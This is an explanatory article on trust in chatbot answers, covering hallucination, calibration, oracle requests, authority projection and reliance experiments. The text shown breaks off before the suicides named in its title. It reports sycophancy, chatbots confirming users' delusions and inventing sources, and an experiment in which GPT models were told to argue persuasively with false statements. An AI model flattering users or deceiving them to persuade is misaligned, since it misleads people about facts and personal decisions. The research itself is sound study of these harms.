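# Trust in chatbot answers, and the suicides and other harms linked to chatbots and fake news

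## What does it mean to trust a chatbot's answer?

A chatbot is a program that replies in ordinary language to what a user types or says. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, run on large language models (LLMs). Developers train an LLM on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations, then train it further to answer as an assistant. People use chatbots to draft letters and write computer code, but also ask them about symptoms, legal disputes, the news and their own despair. Some have acted on the answers, with serious or fatal results.

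In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put its users at 1.2 billion a week. That count may include some people more than once. Radar Digital reported in *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* that OpenAI acknowledges in its own research that multiple accounts, devices and cookies can create duplicates. Microsoft instead estimates the share of people who use AI. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put that share at 17.8% of the world's working-age population in the first quarter of 2026, and the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), gave Microsoft's second-quarter figure as 18.8%. The share was much higher in the global North, at 28.8%, than in the global South, at 16.2%.

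### How a chatbot produces an answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when applications for a grant close, and it replies that, according to the agency's official notice, they close on Friday. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), a study of how people respond to chatbot answers, uses nearly the same example. Producing that reply takes several stages of work.

Developers first train a model on a very large collection of text, most of it from the web. During this stage, called pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. The result is a probability distribution over sequences of words, as Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*. The procedure does not label sentences as true or false. The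 model still learns a great deal of true information, because the text contains it and good predictions often depend on it. For example, the most likely word after "the capital of France is" is also the correct one.

After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate different answers to the same question. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Further training then makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

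When the question about the grant arrives, software adds it to instructions that the company wrote and the user normally doesn't see. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of one. The software picks a piece, adds it to the text, and repeats the cycle until the reply is complete. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers.

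Many products also search the web. Software retrieves pages that match the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model generates its answer from them. This helps a good deal with a question about a grant deadline, since this year's date may be newer than anything in the training text. But it does not guarantee a sound answer. Sadeddine and colleagues note that chatbots with web search sometimes cite a page that only repeats the original source, and sometimes invent a source.

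The words "official notice" also don't show that an answer is based on any source. Biswas and Lin examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from a chatbot. The chatbot's answer referred to research, experts or some other outside authority in 31.9% of them and contained a written-out web address in 1.33%. Their records end in 2025, and saved conversations can lose links that the user saw, so the gap between these two figures may well be smaller in today's products.

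### Why a fluent answer can be false

Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a fluent statement by a language model that is false or has no source. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

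Their explanation starts from the difference between facts that follow a pattern and facts that do not. Spelling has regularities that a model can learn from examples. Birthdays have none: either the training text contains the date often enough for the model to absorb it, or nothing else in the text helps. To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues imagine a sorting test in which half the statements are valid and half are errors. Any language model can serve as the sorter, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that rarely generated errors would therefore also sort well. Where sorting well is impossible, generation has to go wrong too:

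error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of erroneous ones. It is tiny for birthdays, because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch in the model's probabilities that Kalai and colleagues expect to be small after pretraining. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid this bound, but it would be useless as a model of language.

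Later training does not teach models to admit ignorance, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was better than even. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to change their scoring, and doubt that adding a few tests for hallucination would help much while the others still reward guessing.

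Researchers dispute how far this could go. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which reviews the competing explanations, cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. It also cites evidence from Kadavath and colleagues that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. These findings are compatible, because a model may be bound to hallucinate on some inputs and still have an internal signal that it is uncertain. Developers could bring out that signal if their tests rewarded models for expressing uncertainty.

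The grant deadline, like a birthday, is an arbitrary date that may appear on only one or two pages. The deadline also changes every year. If a chatbot gives the wrong day, such as "Friday", its answer reads as smoothly as a correct one.

Training on human ratings introduces a different kind of error. Sharma and colleagues found that people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, as reported in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. The reward model learns these preferences and passes them on to the chatbot. The result is called sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. An applicant who asks "It's Friday, isn't it?" makes "yes" a little more likely, and in a long conversation such agreement can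 build up. But raters also reward correct answers when they can recognise them, and Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which this kind of training reduced hallucinations, including the repetition of conspiracy theories.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

In everyday speech, trusting an answer can mean believing it or acting on it, but researchers separate the two. Trust is an attitude, the user's expectation that the chatbot will help even though the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the act of adopting or following the answer. The applicant trusts the chatbot if she expects its date to be correct without having seen the notice. She relies on it when she writes Friday in her diary and plans her week around it. She might do that despite serious doubts because the agency's phone line is closed, or she might believe the date and never apply. Biswas and Lin are therefore careful about what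 saved conversations can show, since the records contain the user's next message but little of what the user believed or later did.

Suppose the deadline in the notice is actually Wednesday. If the applicant trusts the chatbot's answer of Friday and sends her form on Thursday, she has shown overreliance, which means accepting a wrong answer. Suppose instead that the deadline is Friday, but she believes a friend who remembers it as the following Monday. She loses the grant in this case too, this time through underreliance, which means rejecting a right answer. A warning that makes people more suspicious of every answer could reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

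Calibration is the match between how much a user relies on a chatbot and how often it is right, and it can only be judged over many answers. Suppose the applicant asks about twenty deadlines over several years, and the chatbot gets eighteen right. If she follows all twenty answers, she relies on it slightly too much; if she rejects ten, she relies on it far too little. Following eighteen would match the chatbot's accuracy, but if the two she rejects are correct, she has followed both wrong answers and made four mistakes, when following all twenty would have led to only two. She needs a way to tell the wrong answers from the right ones, and the wording of an answer may not give her one.

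An answer about a deadline can be checked against the notice, but nothing comparable settles whether to leave a partner or quit a job. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLMs as Oracles* that most research on reliance has studied questions with checkable answers, and that on personal questions it is much harder to tell sensible use from overreliance. They therefore looked at what people ask the chatbot to do.

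### An authority or a text generator

A user who treats a chatbot as an authority asks it what is true, what is right or what to do, and defers to the answer. A user who treats it as a text generator sees the answer as the output of a trained program, and judges or checks it before using it. These are two ends of a scale. The applicant who writes down "Friday" and closes the window is near the first end, and she would be nearer the second if she then opened the agency's own page.

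Cheng and colleagues call the first end oracle use. They sort messages by whether users ask the chatbot for a judgment or for material to help them form their own. A user who writes "Should I take a career risk by quitting my job?" is asking the chatbot to decide, while they classify asking for a good place to start as a request for strategy. They make similar distinctions for messages about other people's intentions, right and wrong, and what to say to someone.

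Cheng and colleagues also compare chatbots with older oracles. The Oracle of Delphi gave ambiguous answers, so visitors had to work out the meaning themselves, and even a coin toss can help people notice which result they want. A chatbot's reply tends to be specific and confident, and may lean towards what the user already thinks. Cheng and colleagues fear that people who use chatbots as oracles will lose practice in making their own judgments, though they did not measure this.

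Their categories overlap only partly with the scale described here. They cover subjective personal questions, not facts such as deadlines, and someone who asks only for information may still believe every word of the reply. But the categories do capture how the attitude can depend more on the request than on the person. For example, a man may correct a chatbot's draft of his cover letter line by line, but accept its answer as final when he asks whether his wife still loves him.

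A chatbot can be a text generator and still give good answers. Kalai and colleagues note that people also produce one word at a time when they speak. The way a program puts a sentence together is weak evidence of whether the sentence is true, so the case for checking has to rest on how often the answers are wrong and how much harm a mistake would do.

### How common trust is

Enock and Margetts (2026) give the most detailed recent figures for one country in *Large Language Models in the UK*. In December 2025 they surveyed 2,002 adults online and asked how far they trusted the accuracy of information from chatbots and five other sources, on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". Everyone answered, including people who had never used a chatbot. Each person rated two of six topics, assigned at random, so each percentage below is based on about a third of the sample.

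| Topic | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust them very much |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% |
| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% |
| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% |
| Health | 66.9% | 18.0% |
| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% |

Between 63% and roughly 70% of respondents expressed at least some trust in chatbots on the first five topics, compared with 38% on relationships. Most of that trust was moderate, and fewer than a quarter chose "very much" on any topic. Respondents trusted experts and online search more than chatbots on every topic, and they trusted friends and family more on every topic except climate change. They trusted newspapers, television and social media less than chatbots.

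These levels are probably too high for the country as a whole. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website whose members volunteer for studies. They matched the sample to the UK population by age, gender and region, but did not draw it at random, and 89% of respondents rated their own digital skills as good or very good. About 68% of the sample used a chatbot at least weekly, whereas a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC put weekly use at 35%. This probably raised the measured levels of trust, because use was by far the strongest predictor of trust. Enock and Margetts describe weekly users as 3.27 to 4.54 times more likely than others to trust chatbots, depending on the topic. These numbers come from logistic regressions, so they are most likely ratios of odds rather than of probabilities. If half of the less frequent users trusted chatbots on some topic, fourfold odds would mean that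 80% of weekly users did, which is 1.6 times the share.

A survey taken at one time cannot show whether using chatbots builds trust or whether people who already trust them use them more. It also records what people say about their attitudes but doesn't test which answers they follow. Stated trust and actual use may differ on personal matters, since 31% of weekly users turned to chatbots at least occasionally for personal and emotional support, the use closest to the topic on which respondents trusted them least. Enock and Margetts suggest this may be partly because people choose a source that is always available and that they trust just enough over a better one that is harder to reach.

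## How do people who treat a chatbot as an authority differ from those who treat it as a text generator?

Two large studies in 2026 examined how users treat chatbots by analyzing what they typed. Cheng and colleagues counted requests for a verdict on personal matters. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and outside colleagues looked for users who openly placed the chatbot's judgment above their own.

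### Asking for a verdict or for material

Cheng and colleagues look at four kinds of personal task, two about the user's beliefs and two about the user's actions. In each, they separate oracle requests, which ask for a verdict, from other requests.

| Task | Oracle request | Non-oracle request |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
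| Judging right and wrong | "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" |
| Choosing what to do | "Make a plan for what I should do this evening." | "What are some options for how I could spend this evening?" |
| Finding words for someone | "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | "Here is my draft, make it warmer but still firm" |

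The scheme excludes factual questions, fiction, business letters and computer code, as well as messages in which users only describe their feelings or situation. Some of those users may hope for a verdict, but the text alone isn't enough to tell, and Cheng and colleagues preferred undercounting oracle requests to overcounting them.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, sorted the messages. Cheng and colleagues compared its labels with those of two trained people on 219 messages. The model agreed with one person on 72% of the messages and with the other on 74%, compared with about 11% expected from random guessing among the nine labels. The two people agreed with each other about as much as they agreed with the model. People could therefore reasonably disagree about the label on any single message, and the results are more dependable as averages over thousands of messages.

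Even with better sorting, a request is only indirect evidence of how the user will treat the reply. Someone can ask a friend "Is she upset?" without meaning to take the friend's word for it.

### Who makes oracle requests, and how often

The public data contained about 68,000 prompts. Most came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and Cheng and colleagues had already filtered these for personal or subjective content. The rest came from ThoughtTrace, a 2026 collection from 1,058 people. Even so, only 18% of the WildChat prompts and 38% of the ThoughtTrace prompts fitted one of the eight kinds of request in the table.

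Among those that did, the share of oracle requests depended heavily on the task. When people asked about their beliefs, more than 90% of requests were oracle requests in both WildChat and ThoughtTrace. They hardly ever asked for several readings of a text message or for the considerations on each side of a quarrel. When they were choosing what to do, the share was 44% in WildChat and 45% in ThoughtTrace, and when they were looking for words, it was 56% and 52%.

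In ThoughtTrace, men made oracle requests more often than women, people aged 34 or under more often than older people, and people who used AI at least weekly more often than those who did not use it regularly. Education and topic made no significant difference. In a regression that included all these factors, age and gender were the main predictors.

To follow the same people over time, Cheng and colleagues built a tool that let volunteers analyse their own chat histories and share only the resulting labels. Of the 932 people who began the survey, 139 were eligible and 52 completed the study. Eligibility required, among other things, regular personal use and more than 50 past conversations. The 52 participants' data covered 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026.

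The odds that a personal question from these 52 people was an oracle request rose by a factor of 1.40 a year (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 1.63). If half of a person's personal questions were oracle requests in one year, that would mean about 58% the next year. The calculation compares each person with their own earlier behaviour, so different kinds of users joining the sample cannot explain the rise.

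Oracle requests stayed roughly flat as a share of all messages, including those about code or facts. One reason is that people asked the chatbot to write personal messages for them much less often than before. When Cheng and colleagues excluded writing requests, oracle requests rose as a share of all messages too. Volunteers also sent about twice as many messages each year, and the number of oracle requests per person grew by a factor of 2.27 a year even though their share of all messages barely changed.

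WildChat provides weaker evidence of a rise. The overall share of oracle requests did not change significantly, although requests to interpret a situation became more common and requests for a range of options became rarer. The dataset covers little more than a year and does not track the same people over time. The chatbots in both datasets were also changing, so Cheng and colleagues cannot fully separate changes in users from changes in the chatbots.

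### Users misjudge their own habits

Before the 52 volunteers saw their results, they ranked the ways they used chatbots, and only 12 correctly named their most frequent use. When an oracle use was among a person's three most common uses, 49% of the time that person left it out or ranked it near the bottom, compared with 19% for non-oracle uses. As a group, the volunteers ranked weighing up different perspectives second, but it came second to last in their data. They ranked asking for a decision third, but it was the most common use in their data.

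Some of this mismatch may come from the labels, since a volunteer and a language model can apply a label like "help me decide" differently. But 92% of the volunteers agreed that the report reflected their use accurately, and it surprised many of them. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Afterwards, 25 of the 52 said they used AI about as much as they wanted, 23 said they used it too much and 4 too little. Nineteen planned to make fewer oracle requests, but Cheng and colleagues did not check whether they did.

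Survey answers may not reflect how people actually use chatbots. A person who sincerely describes a chatbot as a brainstorming aid may be asking it for decisions most days. The habit can also vary with circumstances. One volunteer reported handing decisions to AI mainly when stressed or facing a big choice, and working things out alone again once life had settled down.

### What makes an oracle request more likely

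The patterns so far are correlations. Cheng and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment, publishing their plan before they collected the data. They asked 520 people to discuss a decision they were unsure about with a partner labelled either as AI or as another person. Both partners were current language models, and the researchers told the one labelled as a person to imitate an ordinary participant.

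Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages to the partner labelled as AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed human. About 65% of people in the AI group made at least one such request, compared with 51% in the other group. The difference cannot be attributed to the label alone, because a model that imitates a person also writes differently. To reduce this problem, Cheng and colleagues compared participants' second messages, sent after a single reply. The gap remained, at 16.9% against 7.9%, though that one reply could still have contributed. The supposed human was also an anonymous stranger, and people might ask a close friend or a doctor for a decision as readily as they ask a chatbot.

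Before the conversation, participants in the AI group described AI with a metaphor. Those who chose warmer metaphors were more likely to make an oracle request, which asks the AI for a verdict. An increase of one standard deviation in warmth was associated with 55% higher odds of making one. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AI may attract such requests because people see it as both competent and warm.

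The chatbot's own behaviour also matters. An earlier trial randomly assigned 1,015 people to use a flattering, challenging or balanced chatbot for three weeks. Cheng and colleagues applied their typology to the trial's 95,405 messages and found oracle requests in 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that a chatbot's manner affects what people ask of it. Flattery alone cannot explain the difference, since the challenging chatbot had about the same effect. Perhaps people more often ask a chatbot to take sides when it already does so, whether for or against them, but the trial did not test this. The effect was also small, about one extra oracle request per hundred messages, and it did not grow over the three weeks.

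### Users who openly submit to the chatbot

A person can ask a chatbot for a decision and still feel free to ignore it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a stronger attitude that they call authority projection. It occurs when a user regards the assistant as an authority whose guidance is superior or definitive. They rated it at four levels:

- **None:** the user treats the AI as a tool or a peer and can disagree freely.
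- **Mild:** the user occasionally treats it as the authority on some subject, with remarks such as "you're the expert on this".
- **Moderate:** the user regularly places its judgment above their own, as in "you know better than me".
- **Severe:** the user treats it as a sovereign or divine authority and explicitly submits to it.

They applied this scale to 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out plainly irrelevant conversations, such as technical work, and a stronger one rated the rest. Over 95% of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human rating. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a rating of "moderate" would count as a match whether the human had chosen "mild" or "severe".

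Severe cases of authority projection were rare. The Decoder's news article *Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency on Claude* gives the rate of authority projection as 1 in 3,900 conversations. This is probably the rate for severe cases, because the article's figure for vulnerable users, 1 in 300, matches the severe rate that Sharma and colleagues report. If so, fewer than 400 of the 1.5 million conversations were severe cases. Oracle requests were far more common, at around one message in twenty in the three-week trial, although counts of messages and conversations are not directly comparable.

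Even the rare cases are a mixed group. Sharma and colleagues examined the roles users gave the chatbot in 539 conversations. Most often it was an expert, mentor or adviser. Other users called it "Master", treated it as a god, or spoke to it as a parent or husband. But the second-largest group was counted by mistake, because those users had told the chatbot to call *them* master. Some of the remaining conversations were role-play, and some had the word "master" in code comments. The count therefore includes people playing a game as well as people who had given up their own judgment.

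### Authority, false beliefs and regretted actions

Sharma and colleagues were mainly interested in what they call disempowerment, in which a person ends up with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that do not fit their own values. Because a person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, they mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. For example, a conversation scored high if the chatbot confirmed a delusion, or if the user repeatedly left moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot.

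This potential generally rose with the level of authority projection. Sharma and colleagues then searched the conversations with at least moderate potential for signs that it had been realised, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the chatbot had drafted. These signs also became more frequent as authority projection increased. Of the four risk factors they studied, authority projection and emotional attachment were most strongly linked to these signs.

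Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of all conversations, or about 1 in 2,100. Signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600. Some users who had come to believe in a conspiracy ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Others sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had written and regretted it immediately. The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret following advice never tell the chatbot.

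The data cannot show that deferring to the chatbot distorted these people's beliefs. The same model rated deference and distortion from the same transcript, so an intense conversation might score high on both. The order of events is also uncertain. Sharma and colleagues found that false beliefs mostly came from the chatbot agreeing with ideas users already had, and seldom from facts it had invented. A man who already believes that his neighbours are spying on him may start to call the chatbot wise because it agrees. Anthropic acknowledges in *Disempowerment patterns*, its summary of the research, that it sees only snapshots of use and cannot directly confirm harm.

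Sharma and colleagues consider deference harmful only when it leads people to false beliefs, or to choices that they would not recognise as their own. Patients, for example, defer to doctors, usually with good reason.

Users' ratings are a poor guide to when this happens. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues do not report the same for authority projection. Approval fell well below average when users had acted against their values, as one would expect if they regretted it, but stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief, perhaps because they didn't know they had been misled.

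### Does the way people see a chatbot change what they do?

If treating a chatbot as an authority leads people to rely on it too much, changing how they see it should change how they rely on it. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, using three videos, each under five minutes long. One presented LLMs as machines and explained how they generate text, another as tools and described the tasks they suit, and the third as companions with their own intentions. All three had the same narrator, introduction and account of how LLMs learn from data.

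In November 2024, 470 American adults without special knowledge of computing watched one of the videos or no video. They rated from 1 to 7 how much LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions. The average rating was 2.76 in the group that watched the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. The companion video increased ratings for both thinking and feeling, but not for bodily states such as tiredness. The machine and tool videos did not change people's beliefs.

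People who watched the tool video trusted the output of LLMs most, at 4.77 out of 7, and those who watched the companion video trusted it least, at 4.31. The other two groups fell in between. So people can see more of a mind in a chatbot and still trust its output less. The machine and tool videos also made people more confident that they could get an LLM to do what they wanted.

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment with 604 people to measure reliance. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, and before each one they read a reply from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. Half of the replies were correct and, independently, half contradicted themselves. One reply, for example, first said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and later mentioned a complete ban on diving there. Reliance meant giving the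 same answer as Theta.

The videos did not change overall reliance, and people in all four groups gave Theta's answer about 75% of the time. Contradictions had a much larger effect, with people following 85% of consistent replies but only 62% of inconsistent ones. People who had seen the machine video followed 87% of consistent replies and 57% of inconsistent ones, a significantly larger drop than in the group that saw no video.

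This is the most direct evidence that seeing a chatbot as a mechanism can change behaviour, but the change appeared only when a reply had a noticeable flaw. Wrong but coherent replies fooled people just as easily after the machine video, and many false answers are of this kind, for the reasons given in section 1. The questions also had nothing to do with the participants' lives, and Chen and colleagues measured the effect of one short video soon afterwards. Years of regular use might shape habits more strongly or wear the effect away.

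*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) also found a gap between attitude and behaviour. Participants decided how much to donate after talking with an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. They rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but donations did not differ among the three groups. This is a weaker test of whether trust affects behaviour than it seems, because human and AI advisers who named a sum suggested almost the same one (about £36 and £37 on average), and people without an adviser gave similar amounts. If the advice had little effect on donations, greater trust in the adviser was unlikely to change them.

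### Do people who know less about AI defer to it more?

People who treat chatbots as authorities may know less about them than other users do. The closest evidence concerns willingness to use AI. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Tully, Longoni and Appel measured what people actually knew about AI, mostly with multiple-choice tests. Across seven studies, they mostly found that people who knew less were more willing to use it. They also asked 36 executives of a European insurance company which customers to target with AI products, and all 36 chose those who know more about AI.

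The study of students is the closest evidence on how treating a chatbot as an authority differs from treating it as a text generator. Tully and colleagues gave 234 undergraduates a 25-question test, then asked how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments. The five options, in order, were not using it, taking ideas from it, rewriting its draft, checking its text for errors, and handing in its text unchanged. Students with lower test scores tended to choose options later in that order, but the difference was modest. Ten more correct answers went with a drop of about half a point on the five-point scale. The students were also only saying what they would do for imagined assignments.

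Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to a sense of magic. A person who does not know how a program can write a love poem may feel awe when it does, and awe makes the program attractive. In their data, people with lower scores found AI more magical than better-informed people did. They were also keener to use it, even though they rated its abilities lower and feared it more.

In the last study, 1,006 people said whether they would prefer AI or a human for various tasks. People with lower knowledge scores were more willing to choose AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as emotion or humour. Those with higher scores were more willing to choose it for tasks that seem to need only qualities that humans and machines share, such as logic.

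The link between knowing less about AI and using it more is less certain for chatbots. In *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, Inouzhe Valdes (2026) reanalysed the only study in Tully and colleagues' series that asked about past use of AI, which had 401 participants. Tully and colleagues had averaged use across five kinds of product, including image generators and meditation apps. Inouzhe Valdes separated them and adjusted for age, income and several other factors. Lower scores for AI knowledge did not significantly predict use of writing assistants such as ChatGPT, but clearly predicted having tried the other four products. With the original study's adjustments, the link for writing assistants was significant, though still weaker than for the other products. Because the result depends on the adjustments, it is weak evidence that people who know less about AI use chatbots more.

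None of these studies experimentally changed how much participants knew about AI, so other differences between better-informed and less-informed people may affect their use of it. Tully and colleagues call for research on whether teaching people about AI changes their willingness to use it.

### From attitude to harm

Showing that treating a chatbot as an authority causes harm requires evidence that the attitude changes what people ask or accept, that they act on the answers, and that these actions leave them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The two experiments address only the first of these. The AI label probably increases requests for decisions, and the machine video reduces reliance on contradictory replies. Neither experiment followed anyone after the session. The Claude data include signs of real consequences, but they come from single conversations without random assignment.

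No study appears to follow both kinds of user over time and compare what happens to them. A serious alternative explanation is therefore that people in distress may both defer more and come to harm more often, whether or not the deference contributes to the harm. The volunteer who handed over decisions under stress fits this explanation, as does Sharma and colleagues' finding that users' vulnerability and authority projection both rise with signs of distorted beliefs and actions.

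To settle the matter, a study would have to measure people's attitudes at the start, collect their conversations, and later ask them what they did and how it turned out. As a step in this direction, Cheng and colleagues propose having users label a sample of their own messages with their intentions and the outcomes. If 1,000 people contributed 50 conversations each, about 24 of the 50,000 conversations would contain signs that a user had adopted a false belief, based on the rate in the Claude data. That might be enough for a rough comparison of the two kinds of user. Deaths and serious injuries are much rarer, and a study of this size would probably record none. The evidence on those consists mainly of individual cases, with no comparison group.

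### The risk of trusting too little

Some people object that calling a chatbot "only a text generator" now understates what it can do. If a model is usually right, users who dismiss its answers because of how it produces them will make more mistakes. They could end up relying on it too little instead of too much.

A little arithmetic shows when this would happen. Take questions with two possible answers, and let *p* be the share that the chatbot gets right. A user follows a share *c* of its correct answers and a share *w* of its wrong ones. The share of questions that the user gets right is then

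*pc* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*)

If a warning makes the user more suspicious of everything, so that *c* and *w* both fall by the same amount *d*, the user's score changes by −(2*p* − 1)*d*. If the chatbot is right half the time, as Theta was, the score stays the same. If it is right 90% of the time and *d* is ten percentage points, the score drops by eight points. For a warning to raise the score with this chatbot, the share of wrong answers the user follows would have to fall by more than nine times as much as the share of right answers they follow. The same general suspicion therefore lowers the score more as chatbots become more accurate.

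The objection is right about general suspicion, but the machine video made people more sceptical only of replies that contradicted themselves. They followed consistent replies as often as everyone else did. This scepticism could not be expected to help in the experiment, because Chen and colleagues had made half of the contradictory replies correct. In ordinary use, an answer that contradicts itself is probably wrong more often than one that doesn't, so caution would be more useful there.

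Knowing how the technology works does not seem to lower people's opinion of it. The machine video left viewers more positive about LLMs than people who had seen no video. In the studies by Tully and colleagues, better-informed people thought AI was more capable and were more willing to use it for tasks that seem to call for logic. They may still be too reluctant to use it for tasks that seem to need human qualities, but Tully and colleagues measured people's preferences, not how well the AI would have done.

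Users who treat a chatbot as a text generator need only check its answers, not reject them. Checking takes time, though, and may not be worthwhile for a low-stakes question to a very accurate chatbot. It is more worthwhile when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo.

Many of the personal questions that Cheng and colleagues studied have no agreed right answer, so there is no *p* to put into the formula. They do not say which of these decisions people may reasonably hand over to a chatbot. Of their 52 volunteers, 24 wanted an equal balance between direction and help in reaching their own conclusion, 22 leaned towards such help, and 6 preferred to be told what to do. Sharma and colleagues generally want chatbots to support users' own judgment, but for people in acute crisis they put immediate safety first. A person in acute crisis is better off following a chatbot's advice to contact emergency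 services than stopping to weigh it.

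## Can people tell when a chatbot is wrong?

Nobody can check every answer a chatbot gives, so users have to decide which ones to doubt. They can do this well only if wrong answers look different from right ones, or if experience teaches them how much to rely on the chatbot. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), by Jones, Wong and colleagues, reports four preregistered experiments that test both possibilities.

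### Learning from an adviser's record

Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and said how sure they were. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half the size it will be on day ten. The answer is day nine, but day five is tempting. The questions were hard, and students did no better than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in a chat window, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

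The adviser was usually an LLM. The researchers had told it to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, with false statements if necessary. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, in two of them or in none. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. Only some groups saw the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many people adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

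| Experiment | Adviser | Correct answers shown | Adviser right in all four earlier conversations | Right in two | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 (140 adults) | GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
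| 4 (123 adults) | Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

People who saw the correct answers followed a reliable LLM more often than an unreliable one. Without this feedback, the LLM's record made no detectable difference to how often people followed it. The results of Experiment 3 suggest that people failed to notice, or to act on, four wrong answers out of four. The gap between 38% and 48% in that experiment could easily be chance, so it does not show that people preferred the LLM that was always wrong.

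The percentages vary so much between experiments partly because the final questions differed. In Experiments 1 and 2, the final question was one the participant had been very unsure about, and the adviser was right about half the time. In Experiment 3, it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser was always wrong. The 67% figure therefore also reflects a failure, since two-thirds of the participants who had correctly learned that the adviser was reliable gave up a right answer they had been almost certain of. People who use a good chatbot are in much the same position when it makes a mistake after many correct answers.

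In Experiment 4, most people trusted the LLM from the start. In their first conversation with it, 83% of those who disagreed with it came to agree. Four correct answers did not clearly raise this rate, though one exploratory comparison found an increase. The rate fell when people learned that the LLM had made mistakes.

Across all conversations in Experiment 4, including those where the adviser agreed with the participant, people ended up with the LLM's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time. But the human advisers were other participants, who often didn't know the answer and had to argue against their own view about half the time. A doctor or a physics teacher might have done much better.

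Everyone in Experiment 4 saw the correct answers, so the finding that people do not learn without feedback comes only from students at one American university. Participants earned nothing extra for being right, and all five conversations took place in one session. GPT-4.5 is an older model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. The most important limitation is probably that the chatbot was instructed to persuade. Chatbots in ordinary use mostly make mistakes without any such instruction, and these mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than a deliberate argument for a wrong answer.

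### Noticing an error and trusting the adviser anyway

Participants were somewhat able to tell when the LLM was wrong. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, people who received no feedback and disagreed with the LLM adopted its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. They had strong opinions on these questions. Yet people who had resisted several wrong answers were no more sceptical in the final conversation than people whose LLM had been right throughout.

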